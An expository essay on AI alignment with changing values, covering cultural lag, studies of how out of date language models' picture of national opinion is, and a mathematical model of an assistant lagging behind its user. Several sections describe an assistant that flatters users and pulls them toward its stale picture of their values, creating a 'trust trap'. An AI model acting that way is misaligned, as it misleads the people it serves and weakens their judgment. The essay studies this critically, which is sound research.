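# Can AI Systems Stay Responsive to People and Their Institutions as Social Change Speeds Up?

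## The question and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want. What people want changes over time, and so do the laws and customs through which they hold one another to account. Much of the field nevertheless treats what people want as fixed. Developers collect judgements from people, train a model on them and release it. The question is whether AI systems can keep responding to people and their institutions as both change, possibly at increasing speed.

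Suppose a furniture maker buys its timber through an AI agent, meaning an AI system that plans and takes actions over many steps with little supervision. The purchasing manager told the agent to find sound oak at the lowest price from any supplier that declares its wood legal. Nobody objected at the time, and the model behind the agent had learned from text and human ratings of the same period that a supplier's own declaration was good enough. Two years later, journalists show that one large sawmill has been felling protected forest. Customers start asking where the oak comes from, rival firms drop the mill, and parliament passes a law requiring buyers to hold independent proof of origin. The agent keeps ordering from the mill, whose prices have fallen because its other buyers have left.

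Whether the agent has gone wrong depends on what one expects it to follow. It follows the instruction its user gave. It probably no longer follows her current preferences, since she reads the same news as everyone else and would now pay more for clean oak, but has not thought to tell the agent. Her current preferences may also differ from the norms of the trade. If a manager still wanted the cheapest oak despite the scandal, her agent could serve her present wishes perfectly and still break with what other buyers accept. Being answerable to an institution is different again, because a regulator can fine the firm, or a court can set the contract aside, whether or not the agent has detected that the rules have changed.

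### Preferences, norms and institutions

A preference is what a person would choose or rank higher, such as oak over ash at the same price. Preferences can be unstable or incomplete, and other people shape them. A salesman, for example, may reverse the manager's ranking. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, add that people pursue several aims at once and that these aims conflict in changing ways, so people's behaviour may not fit any single formula for what they are trying to maximise. A value is a lasting view of what matters, and it helps to explain and correct a person's passing preferences. If the manager cares about old forests, that value explains why she would regret the cheap order once she learned where the wood came from.

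A norm is a shared expectation about acceptable conduct, sustained by other people's reactions. "Nobody buys from that mill" becomes a norm among furniture makers when they treat those who do buy from it coldly. An institution is a lasting set of formal or informal rules and roles that a group uses to coordinate and to settle what is allowed. Courts and parliaments are obvious examples. In *Alignment is social* (2025), the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield also counts colleagues' talk about whether it was all right to leave the milk out in the office kitchen, because such talk follows its own rules. Coordination means that people fit their actions to what they expect of each other. In Hadfield's example, one person fetches water while another picks berries, which makes sense only if each is confident of getting a share of what the other brings back.

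Responsiveness is the degree to which the conduct of an AI system or an institution changes when people's preferences change. An agent that switches mills within a week of the manager changing their mind is more responsive than one that switches when its developer next retrains the model. Participation means acting within an institution while bound by its rules and subject to its sanctions. A foreign company that sells furniture in France participates in French commercial law in this sense, because it can sue and may have to pay damages, even though it has no vote. Hadfield uses the word in a stronger sense, to mean having a share in making or applying the rules, for example by voting or sitting on a jury. She holds that AI agents could align with human institutions without having such a share.

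### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds of alignment by whose goals count. A system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator (the person or firm that creates, runs and controls it), regardless of the effects on anyone else. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities, the economists' term for effects on people who neither agreed to them nor received compensation.

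Their example of direct alignment without social alignment is a developer, Mark, who builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. The model does so, but it also sharply increases political polarisation. When Mark finds out, he does not change course. In a variant, the polarisation dismays him. The same model, with the same effects, then also counts as a failure of direct alignment, because the goal he gave it left out something he cared about. The verdict on direct alignment can therefore change even if only the operator's state of mind changes, which is a problem for anyone who wants to certify a system just once.

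Direct alignment is already hard, because the operator has to work out what she wants and convey it, and the system has to turn it into the right actions. Korinek and Balwit describe a phone assistant that is told to "call Jon" at eleven at night and calls the user's boss. The user meant his brother, who is listed in his contacts as "Jonathan". The timber agent made no such mistake when the manager set it up, but it went wrong later, as her wishes and the law changed.

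Social alignment is also difficult because society may have no consistent wishes to follow. Suppose three voters rank three policies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, so each policy loses to another. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, under a few mild conditions, the only method of combining individual rankings that always avoids this kind of problem is to let one person decide everything. Korinek and Balwit therefore use what they call a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of options unranked. For example, nearly everyone may agree that A is better than both B and C, but disagree about which of those two is better. A system is socially aligned if its choices never contradict the rankings that people generally agree on. Larger groups tend to agree on less, so a system that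 answers to humanity as a whole would have rather little guidance.

This standard seems right but incomplete, because it describes alignment only at a single moment. Korinek and Balwit touch on change over time when they discuss a perfectly altruistic operator, who wants only what society wants. She would solve the problem of social alignment, but if society's preferences changed and hers did not, she would become a dictator. They consider this a significant risk wherever no democratic process can correct her. Their point applies equally to a developer who, with the best intentions, trains a model on the public's views and then keeps it in service for years.

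Hadfield objects to the starting point. In her account, societies did not arrive at their rules by adding up preferences. Norms result from many people continually adjusting to one another, so even a careful list of them starts to go out of date at once. Her example is mask-wearing during the COVID pandemic, when what counted as acceptable kept changing and had many sources. On this view, a system must be able to find out what a community accepts now. Theories of norm enforcement and of contractualist alignment (which aims at what people could agree on) also address this problem. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because a partial ordering can be used to judge a system's conduct at a given date even if, as Hadfield argues, the system cannot safely store that ordering.

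Until recently, societies imposed norms only on the operator of an AI system, who then had to make the system comply. Korinek and Balwit call this social alignment by extension, and it suffices only if the operator obeys the norms and the system follows the operator without error. In the timber case, the new law binds the firm, but the firm's agent is still following a two-year-old instruction. Korinek and Balwit therefore favour imposing some norms directly on AI systems as well. This can also make enforcement easier, because it is easier to establish whether an algorithm is biased than whether individual loan officers were.

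### Why speed matters

In 1922, the American sociologist William Fielding Ogburn gave the name "cultural lag" to the idea that rules trail behind the conditions they govern. He held that machines, factories and other material things change first, and that the laws and customs people use to live with them change after a delay, during which the old rules fit badly.

Ogburn's main test of the idea was the industrial accident in the United States. The common law of negligence, which made whoever was at fault pay, worked tolerably well while tools were simple and accidents few. When railways and powered machinery arrived, employers gained a series of legal defences. A worker could lose his claim because he had accepted the risk by taking the job, because he had been careless himself, or because a fellow worker had caused the accident. Reforms only partly weakened these defences. In the first decade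 of the twentieth century, insurers in New York paid out on about one in eight reported injuries. Ogburn judged that the country had needed compensation laws, which make payment almost automatic, since some time between 1850 and 1870. Most industrial states had them by about 1915, a lag of 45 to 65 years.

The idea's weak point is that dating the start of a lag requires deciding when the law ought to have changed, which Ogburn admitted was difficult. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the idea's history, reports that critics attacked it as subjective but many intellectuals kept using it. The objection is weaker if lag is measured against what people themselves want, because one can ask them and compare their answers with what the system does. Someone still has to choose whom to ask and what to ask them. The difference between what people want and what the system does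 is a tracking lag, the distance between a moving target and whatever follows it.

Cultural lag is closely related to what lawyers call the pacing problem. Technology changes faster than legislatures, regulators and courts, so some activities fall under obsolete rules and others under none. A law can also stop working without any change to its wording. As Korinek and Balwit point out, when surveillance took a great deal of labour, governments reserved it for high-value targets, and a legal limit on mass surveillance would have been redundant. The lack of a limit began to matter once AI greatly reduced the labour required.

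Legal scholars disagree about the remedy. Lyria Bennett Moses doubts that lawmakers can solve the problem by writing statutes that mention no particular technology. She argues that such statutes may deal properly with existing technologies and still fail when new ones arrive, and that the aim should be a legal system that continues to treat different technologies fairly as they evolve. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article, attacks the assumption that new technology calls for new law. It accepts that new statutes are sometimes sensible, but argues that the urge to legislate is more often stronger than the justification. The ordinary law of contract and fraud supports this view, since it already covers much of what a purchasing agent does. The requirement of independent proof of origin is a counterexample, because the old rules accepted a supplier's declaration alone.

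Some lag is better than none. Hadfield observes that people need some confidence about tomorrow's rules to specialise and trade, and that successful groups have had to balance this stability against the ability to adapt. For example, a firm will hesitate to sign a timber contract in spring if it cannot tell what will be lawful in autumn.

An institution can keep up with fast change by revising its rules on a fixed schedule if the pace is steady, but if change keeps accelerating, any fixed schedule eventually becomes too slow. Suppose a ministry revises its timber rules every five years. If conditions drift by two units a year, the rules are never more than ten units out of date. If the pace of change doubles after every revision, the error grows to twenty and then to forty. To hold it at ten, the ministry would have to halve the interval between revisions each time the pace doubled. The same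 arithmetic applies to a company that retrains its model once a year.

There are some reasons to expect acceleration. Ogburn thought that inventions tend to accumulate exponentially, because each one gives later inventors more elements to combine. The sociologist Hartmut Rosa distinguishes the acceleration of technology, of social change (in institutions, knowledge and personal relationships) and of the pace of life, and he thinks the three reinforce one another. He also describes a "shrinking of the present", in which past experience remains a reliable guide to the future for less time. But faster technological change is not in itself evidence that people's values are changing faster, so the two need to be measured separately.

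Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the much stronger forecast that, if AI can substitute for human researchers, it would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. At ten times the speed, the thirteen days of the Cuban Missile Crisis would shrink to about 31 hours, but human deliberation would not speed up merely because technology had. The timber agent went wrong without any such acceleration, after one change of opinion and one new statute.

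### The hope and the doubt

The hopeful view is that AI systems can fit into existing laws, markets and customs as earlier powerful actors did. The usual precedent is the business corporation, an artificial entity that can own property, make contracts and appear in court. Someone with a claim against a corporation can sue it and seize its assets without tracing the people behind it. Hadfield suspects that AI agents that sign supply contracts will end up with a similar legal status because it is convenient in the same way, though she stresses that societies have a choice. Informal pressure might also work on AI agents. Other buyers could refuse to deal with an agent that still orders from the disgraced mill, and Hadfield asks whether people would want agents themselves to boycott a company that discriminates in hiring.

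The corporate precedent has two problems. Hadfield herself thinks that the United States was wrong to extend free speech rights to corporations, which allowed them to put money into politics, and that it failed to build institutions able to control the most powerful ones. Corporations also consist of people. Korinek and Balwit note that informal norms reach companies and governments only through their human members, who can feel shame or pressure from colleagues. Such norms may have no way to influence an agent that runs a business with nobody inside it. One solution would be to hold a human owner responsible for everything the agent does, but in August 2025 Hadfield could point to no working system for registering agents and tracing them to their owners. Courts and legislatures are also slow, so it is quite possible that the network will come too late for AI agents or fail to bind them.

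A member of Hadfield's audience worried that if AI systems take over the work of institutions, those institutions may drift away from the people they serve, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment. Institutions have always had to work through people, who could resist if they disliked what an institution was doing, in the extreme case by an uprising. Hadfield replied that aligning agents with institutions does not mean giving them votes or seats on juries. That is a fair answer about formal rights, but a weaker one to the worry about dependence, because institutions can come to need people less even if agents never gain those rights.

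The timber agent will do what people want only if several conditions hold. Its developer needs recent enough evidence of people's wishes. The agent has to follow the manager when her views change, without nudging her back towards its stored picture of her, because it would then look responsive when she was the one adjusting. Somebody has to ask the wider public again from time to time what it wants, and decide whose answers count. The agent has to recognise what other buyers now accept, and somebody has to be able to penalize it or its owner for a breach. All of this has to happen at roughly the speed of the changes, through institutions that people can still steer. Some of these conditions can make up for the failure of others. A fine can correct an agent whose training is out of date, and an attentive agent can respect a new norm before any court enforces it. No other condition can make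 up for the loss of institutions that people can steer, since an agent that faithfully followed institutions people could no longer steer would carry their errors into every order it placed.

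## How a model learns what people want, and how out of date that is

The timber agent drew on two kinds of evidence about acceptable wood. One was in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The other was the purchasing manager's instruction, which the agent's software gave the model with every order. Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, make a similar distinction between ways of fitting AI systems to a culture: developers can change the weights or change the text the model works from. A company can rewrite an instruction in an afternoon, but changing the weights takes more training, so the instruction is easier to keep up to date.

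### What training puts into the weights

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text and the developer's software adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors. To continue a forum argument about logging plausibly, a model needs some representation of what the people in it approve of, so it learns attitudes along with grammar. The text comes from all the people whose writing a developer can collect, few of whom wrote it to train a model. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* mentions public web pages, forums, blogs and posts. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), Claude Opus 5 learned from more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web crawls, licensed and private collections, printed texts and the output of other models.

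Anthropic's crawler gathered pages for that model from March 2024 to July 2026, and the model entered the EU market on 23 July 2026. But a page fetched in 2026 may hold text written in 2009, and the summary doesn't break the data down by date of writing. EU law requires such summaries. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* assessed 80 of them and reports that many are vague or incomplete.

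Developers also publish a knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model may know nothing about events. An older edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* gives two dates for each model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public information up to July 2025, but considered its knowledge most reliable only up to January 2025. This is probably because people keep writing about a month for years afterwards, so the training data contains less about the last months before the cutoff. Thin coverage probably makes a shift in opinion harder to detect than an event, because a single news story can report a new statute, while a change in attitudes shows only across many texts.

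After pretraining, developers use human feedback to turn a predictor of text into an assistant. Usually, a person compares two answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict such choices, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records that OpenAI trained its o3 and o4-mini models partly on material from users, human trainers and researchers. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* explains that users can opt out. Anthropic draws on chats from users who send feedback or agree to share their data, and may add data from its own employees' use of unreleased models. This feedback therefore overrepresents people willing to share their data. It also preserves the standards people held when they gave it. If a rater once approved an answer that accepted a supplier's own declaration,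 that judgment influences the model's weights, and a developer that reuses old comparisons carries it into newer models.

The third source is the model specification, a written statement of how the model should behave. Anthropic calls its own a constitution, and says on its Transparency Hub that later training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in that document (Anthropic, 2026). IBM explains in an overview of the Claude models that the constitution shapes the synthetic examples on which Anthropic trains them. The developer's staff write such a document, sometimes after consulting the public, and can revise it at any time. A person can read it and find an outdated sentence, which nobody can do with ten trillion tokens of training data. But a revision changes the weights only when the developer trains on it, and a customer who stays with an older model keeps the older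 rules.

Anthropic tells customers that a dated version of a model never changes, and it recommends such versions to businesses that want consistent behaviour. Getting more recent weights therefore means switching to another model. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Models overview* listed June 2026, apparently as the cutoff, for all four of its current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026 for the company's most capable model. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, began to offer that model on 8 September and promises in its own *GPT-6 Astra* not to retire it before 8 September 2027, when its knowledge will be more than sixteen months old. Some models last far longer. In June 2026 Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* still listed Claude Opus 3, with training data up to August 2023. EU rules require disclosure but set no schedule for retraining. A provider that trains a released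 model further must update its public summary every six months, or sooner after a major change, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

### What can change after release

Operator instructions, which developers call the system prompt, are the standing text a company uses to set up a model for its product. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes part of Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 5. In it, Anthropic tells the model that the company suspended access to two other models on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic adds that these events came after the model's training cutoff and that the model should look for newer information when it can search. Somebody at Anthropic noticed this gap in the model's knowledge and filled it within weeks. A gradual change in what people find acceptable has no date or press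 release, so it is much less likely to prompt such an update. The timber manager's instruction stood for two years, though she could have changed it in a minute.

Some assistants also store notes about a user and add them to later conversations. The user supplies these notes, often without noticing, and any conversation can update them. They go out of date when she changes her mind and does not mention it. For example, a note that the manager wants the cheapest legal oak can remain after she stops wanting it, and the assistant may give it more weight than newer evidence about buyers in general because it is about her.

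Live retrieval, in which a model searches the web or a company's files as it works, is the most up-to-date channel. It draws on material from journalists, public bodies and the company's own staff, and a search could have found the sawmill story on the day it appeared. But the agent has to run that search, and an agent filling an order has no obvious reason to check whether a familiar supplier has been disgraced. The customer may also have turned off web search, which Anthropic notes an administrator can do.

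Keeping this material current takes human work. Dennison and colleagues interviewed 17 developers and specialists behind eight non-profit services in seven countries. One is a health service that reaches about 350,000 women in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria, largely by text message. They concluded that the people who curated, adapted and checked the systems mattered more to safe and useful results than technical expertise alone. If a firm does not pay for this work, its assistant falls back on its weights, and the age of the values in them becomes important.

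### How old the values in the weights are

A model's picture of what people want may be older than its knowledge cutoff, which dates only the newest text it learned from. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared four models with the World Values Survey, which has questioned people around the world in waves since 1981. The paper used 40 countries surveyed at least three times between about 1999 and 2023, which gave 134 country-waves, each the result for one country in one wave. It used ten indicators, such as national pride and the qualities parents want in children, to place each country on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival") to an emphasis on tolerance, equality and participation ("self-expression").

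The researchers then asked each model to estimate what share of a population would choose each answer. One prompt named no country, another named the country, and a third named the country and the year of a survey. They asked each question ten times and averaged the estimates. For scale, the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's most recent surveyed position. When it named the country, the average error fell to between 0.15 and 0.24. Error varied more between countries than between models, from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. To find out which period a model's answers reflected, Daryani and colleagues identified the survey wave closest to the answer it gave when the prompt named a country but no year. They call this wave the implicit anchor, and they calculated it for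 the 36 countries whose values had moved appreciably. The last column of the table covers the ten countries that moved steadily in one direction.

| Model | Error against latest survey | Countries for which the latest wave was closest | Average lag behind latest survey | Share of real movement reproduced (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 36% | 7.0 years | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 42% | 6.0 years | 58% |
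| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | about 57% | 4.7 years | 68% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | about 57% | 4.5 years | 56% |

Part of the measured lag may be noise. The anchor can be the latest wave or an earlier one, but never a later one, so random error in a model's placement of a country can only add to the lag. With three or four waves per country, a model whose answers matched a wave at random would come closest to the latest one for about 30% of countries and would trail by a little over one wave on average. Claude's figures, 36% and 0.97 waves, are not far from that, while Gemini's, about 57% and 0.67 waves, are clearly better than chance. Three of the four models also placed countries too far towards self-expression, the direction in which most countries had been moving, whereas a simple delay would have left them short of the surveyed position. It seems safer to say that the models mix values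 from across two decades, with some extra weight on recent years, than to say that Claude holds the values of seven years before the survey.

The tests of change over time give firmer evidence because the prompts named the year of each survey, so the models had the information they needed to tell 2000 from 2018. They got the broad direction of change right for most countries. The angle between the model's movement and the real one was under 90 degrees for 83 to 92% of countries, and under 45 degrees for 50 to 69%. But nearly all the countries had moved towards the secular and self-expression ends of the map, so a model could do well by applying the same shift to every country.

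Daryani and colleagues therefore shuffled each model's steps between periods. If a model had reproduced the timing of a country's changes as well as their direction, shuffling should worsen its match with the survey. The match worsened for Gemini and, barely, for Claude. GPT and Qwen showed no clear effect in the full sample, and only Gemini's result held up in every check. Qwen reproduced the largest share of the change but reproduced its timing least well, which suggests it relied more on a general theory of modernisation than on knowledge of particular countries. All four models also showed more change than the survey did in the four most stable countries, though four cases are too few to prove a tendency.

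The models had the most trouble with reversals. Six countries, including India, Japan and Zimbabwe, had turned back sharply from their earlier course, so the four models had 24 chances between them to reproduce a reversal. They turned sharply at the right wave in seven cases, and covered at least half the real distance in only four of those. Claude turned Zimbabwe by 150 degrees at the right wave but moved it only 19% as far as the survey did. An assistant with this weakness would be least accurate when a society changes direction, which is when people most need it to be up to date.

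Stating the latest survey year in the prompt hardly helped either, changing the models' accuracy by between -0.005 and +0.009 units compared with naming the country alone. Daryani and colleagues point out that the weights may still contain better historical information that such a simple prompt does not bring out.

Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoCulture*, found much the same using a different method. They compared answers to the same question in the same country in an earlier and a later year, rather than condensing each country into a point on a map. They drew 10,360 such comparisons from the World Values Survey and a second international programme, covering 72 countries from 1985 to 2022. They measured change by how many respondents' answers would have to move along the scale, and how far, for the earlier results to match the later ones. This measure can detect shifts in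 opinion even when the most common answer stays the same. In Bangladesh, for example, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018, but "very bad" remained the most common answer.

Saha and colleagues tested six models, from the older GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 to GPT-5.4. For each model, they first removed the quarter of question-and-country combinations where its knowledge was weakest, so that ignorance of a country would not be mistaken for insensitivity to time. Where opinion had changed at least moderately, a model's estimates for the two years were both closest to the same survey in 80 to 87% of pairs, and each was closest to its own year's survey in only 9 to 15%. When the real shift was larger, the models were better at estimating its direction but captured a smaller share of its size. When the prompt gave no year, the estimates best matched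 the newest survey in only 46 to 48% of cases. Naming a year helped about as often as it hurt, except that naming the earlier year improved the estimates where opinion had since changed very strongly.

### Closest to the latest survey, yet years behind

An earlier study, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025), seems to contradict these findings. It compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with the last three waves of the World Values Survey, on 75 questions common to all three waves, and both models agreed most closely with the latest wave. The researchers suggest this is because the people who give feedback on models live today, and because mobile internet and social media have made recent opinion much easier to collect.

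Most of the conflict comes from how the results are averaged. Suppose a model's picture of country A lies 0.10 units from the latest survey and 0.30 from one held twelve years earlier. For country B the distances are 0.20 and 0.18, and for country C they are 0.20 and 0.19. The average distance is about 0.17 from the latest survey and 0.22 from the older one, so the latest survey fits better overall. But the model's picture is closer to the older survey for B and C, which gives lags of zero, twelve and twelve years, or eight on average. Daryani and colleagues found both patterns in their data. Averaged across countries, every model fitted the latest wave best and earlier waves progressively worse, but for many individual countries an older wave was closest.

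Liu and colleagues also tested a narrower group of countries, keeping only those whose opinions a model already matched about as closely as the world average did, and they used the model's default answers. Daryani and colleagues had the models describe named countries, including some on which the models' information was poor. A model's default answers can reflect fairly current opinions even when its description of Thailand is outdated.

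The newest survey results are years old, which limits all three studies. When Saha and colleagues wrote, the World Values Survey had not released its eighth wave. In the sample of Daryani and colleagues, the latest results date from 2017 for Argentina, 2018 for Germany and 2023 for India. If a model is six years behind the latest survey, its picture of a country last surveyed in 2018 dates from about 2012. The true lag could also be smaller than it appears. If opinion in a country has moved back toward earlier views since 2018, a model that matched today's opinion exactly might be closest to an older wave, and the method would count that as lag. New surveys would settle this, but they take years, and the models people use daily are changing in the meantime.

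### Whose values the models reflect

The weights are also uneven across places. Daryani and colleagues review early studies, which found that models' answers resembled opinion in the United States and in other English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Liu and colleagues compared newer models' answers with opinion in 66 countries on 144 questions and found a similar pattern. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar. Its answers were not especially close to Chinese opinion, even though a Chinese company made it.

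The mix of languages on the web only partly explains this pattern. DeepSeek-R1 also came surprisingly close to Mongolia and Slovakia. In the study by Daryani and colleagues, four of the five least accurate placements were Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, even though most countries in that region have plenty of text online.

Naming the country in the prompt corrects much of the skew. It removed roughly 60 to 70% of the models' error in the study by Daryani and colleagues. In tests by Liu and colleagues, telling GPT-5 to answer as someone from China raised its match with Chinese opinion from 0.835 to 0.895, which is about DeepSeek-R1's default match with American opinion. This doesn't work for every model. The equivalent instruction slightly lowered the match between Aya 23, an older model, and German opinion. Liu and colleagues also found that writing the prompt in the country's language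 helped in more than 82% of 240 comparisons, but other work cited by Daryani and colleagues found no consistent benefit from changing the language, so this remedy is less certain.

Naming a country does not correct the loss of accuracy when opinion moves. Saha and colleagues measured how often a model estimated both the earlier and the later survey accurately. On World Values Survey questions where opinion had stayed stable, the rate was 71 to 73% in Western countries, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa. Where opinion had shifted strongly, it fell to 35% in Western countries and to 16% on average in the Middle East and North Africa and in South and Southeast Asia. The gap was smaller in the other survey programme. Results also varied by topic. On democracy, one of the topics that models estimated best while opinion was stable, the rate fell from 71% to 17% after larger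 shifts. An audit that compares models with a single survey would miss this drop, and would probably pass a model as fair to a country whose political opinions it would soon estimate wrongly.

### Describing values and acting on them

All these studies measured how well models describe what populations think or, in the default tests, which population the models' answers resemble. None tested what an assistant does with a user's money or a firm's orders. The timber agent might estimate correctly that most furniture buyers now want independent proof of origin and still buy from the disgraced mill, because its instructions put price first. An assistant with an outdated picture of Thailand may still serve a Thai user well if she tells it what she wants and it acts on that. A perfect national average could even harm her, since she may disagree with most other Thais.

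A test of Claude Sonnet 5.5 shows that a model's behavior can change while its learned knowledge stays the same. Anthropic gave the model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, each pair written from opposite sides, and had another Claude model grade the answers. Without added instructions, Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view 41.4% of the time. On Anthropic's website, where the system prompt directs it to engage even-handedly, it did so 60.2% of the time. Both settings used the same weights, so the model had the same learned knowledge of rival opinions in each.

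## How far an assistant lags behind changing values

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) mathematically models what happens when someone whose views are changing relies on an assistant with an outdated picture of people. Surveys can show how outdated that picture is, but not how it affects the user. In the model, the assistant both learns from its user and influences her. If the purchasing manager's assistant keeps presenting timber as a question of price, she may go on seeing it that way for longer than she would have on her own.

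### The equations

The model represents a set of values as a point in a space with many axes. Each axis stands for one attitude, such as the weight a person gives to price or to the survival of old forests, and points lie close together when the values are similar. V is what the user values now, and M is the assistant's stored picture of V. E stands for conditions: the values that would serve the user best, given the technology, economy and customs around her. V and M change as follows:

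dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the user's values and the assistant's picture of them change. The user learns from experience at the rate w, so if w is 0.05, experience moves her 5% of the way towards E in each time step. The influence strength, α, sets how strongly the assistant pulls her towards its stored picture, M. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" because they expect people to trust an assistant that behaves consistently with their values, and so to absorb more from it. The assistant updates M at the rate λ. If λ is 0.1, each step replaces a tenth of the old picture with the user's present values, so M is an average of her past values weighted towards recent ones.

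Suppose that conditions move in a straight line at a constant speed v. The user and the assistant eventually follow at the same speed, each a fixed distance behind. The assistant moves at λ times its distance from the user, so that distance must be v/λ. It therefore pulls her back with a force of αv/λ. To keep moving at v, she needs a forward pull of v + αv/λ, and experience supplies w times her distance from E. Dividing by w gives her lag, and adding v/λ gives the assistant's:

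- User behind conditions: (α + λ)v/(λw)
- Assistant behind conditions: (α + λ + w)v/(λw)
- Assistant behind user: v/λ

Without an assistant, the user's lag would be v/w. The assistant multiplies that lag by 1 + α/λ, so the proportional increase depends on how strongly the assistant influences her compared with how fast it updates.

The table applies these formulas to the default settings of the paper's simulations (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002) and to a speed ten times higher. Benefit is exp(−2 × distance²), which is 1 when the values behind an action fit conditions exactly and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. When the assistant acts for the user, the benefit depends on its distance from E instead of hers.

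| | v = 0.002 | v = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| User's lag without an assistant | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| User's lag with an assistant | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| Assistant's lag | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Gap between user and assistant | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Probability of using the assistant | 99.8% | 82% |
| Benefit without an assistant | 0.997 | 0.73 |
| Benefit with an assistant | 0.98 | 0.16 |

The lag of 0.08 is not a forecast, because these settings were not estimated from data and a time step could be a day or a year. The doubling of the lag is more informative, since it depends only on the ratio of α to λ. But the lag doubles only if conditions keep moving in the same direction, and in the simulations they move in random directions, in steps of length 0.002. The paper does not calculate the typical lag for that case, but under the same equations the user is about 0.0085 from E with an assistant and 0.0064 without one,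 so the assistant increases the distance by only a third.

### The trust trap

A user may not notice that her assistant has fallen behind, because she judges it by how well it agrees with her and her own values are out of date too. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In the model, she uses the assistant with probability exp(−5 × gap²), where the gap is the distance between her values and the assistant's picture of them. At the higher speed, her values are 0.8 behind conditions and she has lost most of the benefit, but the gap is only 0.2, so she still uses the assistant 82% of the time.

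The gap does not depend on influence strength, α. At the original speed, raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 triples the user's lag, from 0.08 to 0.24, but the gap stays at 0.02, so she has no more reason than before to stop using the assistant. Conditions would have to move about 19 times as fast as in the default case for use to fall to half, and at that speed her lag would be 1.5.

The model exaggerates the trap by keeping α the same however little the user consults the assistant, although an assistant she has abandoned should have no influence. If α shrinks in proportion to use, her lag at ten times the default speed is 0.73 instead of 0.8. The trap still exists over a wide range of speeds, because the extra lag caused by the assistant grows until conditions move about 16 times as fast as in the default case. Beyond that speed, disuse begins to reduce the extra lag.

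Flattery makes the trap harder to escape. Tomašev and colleagues add a sycophancy index s, between 0 and 1, which reduces the gap that the user perceives. The probability of use becomes exp(−5(1 − s) × gap²). With s at 0.9, use at ten times the default speed rises from 82% to 98%, and the gap at which use would fall to 50% rises from 0.37 to about 1.2.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this effect. In two experiments with 1,604 people on advice about personal conflicts, participants rated a flattering assistant's answers about 9% higher than a non-flattering one's. They also trusted the flattering assistant more and were more willing to use it again. But a single exchange about a quarrel can't show whether people would keep using an assistant for years if its picture of them was outdated.

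More flattery does not always bring more trust. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated their trust in a deliberately objective assistant at 3.73 out of 5 and in an ordinary one at 4.26. The ordinary assistant, which already flattered users a good deal, also scored higher than two versions designed to flatter. Conversation length hardly differed between the versions. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which flattery from a very friendly assistant reduced trust because users found it inauthentic or manipulative. A formula in which flattery can only increase use is therefore too simple, but the higher trust in the ordinary assistant than in the objective one still weakens the hope that users will leave an assistant that indulges them.

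### When change keeps accelerating

The formulas for the lag assume that conditions change at a constant speed. If that speed rises steadily, the lag grows without limit. This follows from extending the paper's equations and is not one of its own results. Suppose the speed starts at zero and rises by 0.000002 per step, reaching 0.002 after 1,000 steps and 0.02 after 10,000. With the default settings, the user's lag soon equals 40 times the speed of change 45 steps earlier, which is about 0.08 after 1,000 steps and 0.8 after 10,000. Without an assistant, the lag would also grow without limit, but half as fast.

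Control engineers know this pattern from systems that follow a moving target this way. According to a table from the University of Alberta, these systems have no lasting error after the target makes a single jump, a constant error when it moves at a steady speed, and an error that grows without limit when it accelerates steadily.

Faster updating by the assistant cannot stop the lag from growing as change speeds up. Even if λ were so high that the assistant's picture of the user was always current, the user's own lag would still be v/w, which rises with v. To hold that lag constant, w must rise in proportion to v, so people must learn from experience twice as fast when conditions change twice as fast. The same relationship applied to the ministry that revised its timber rules every five years.

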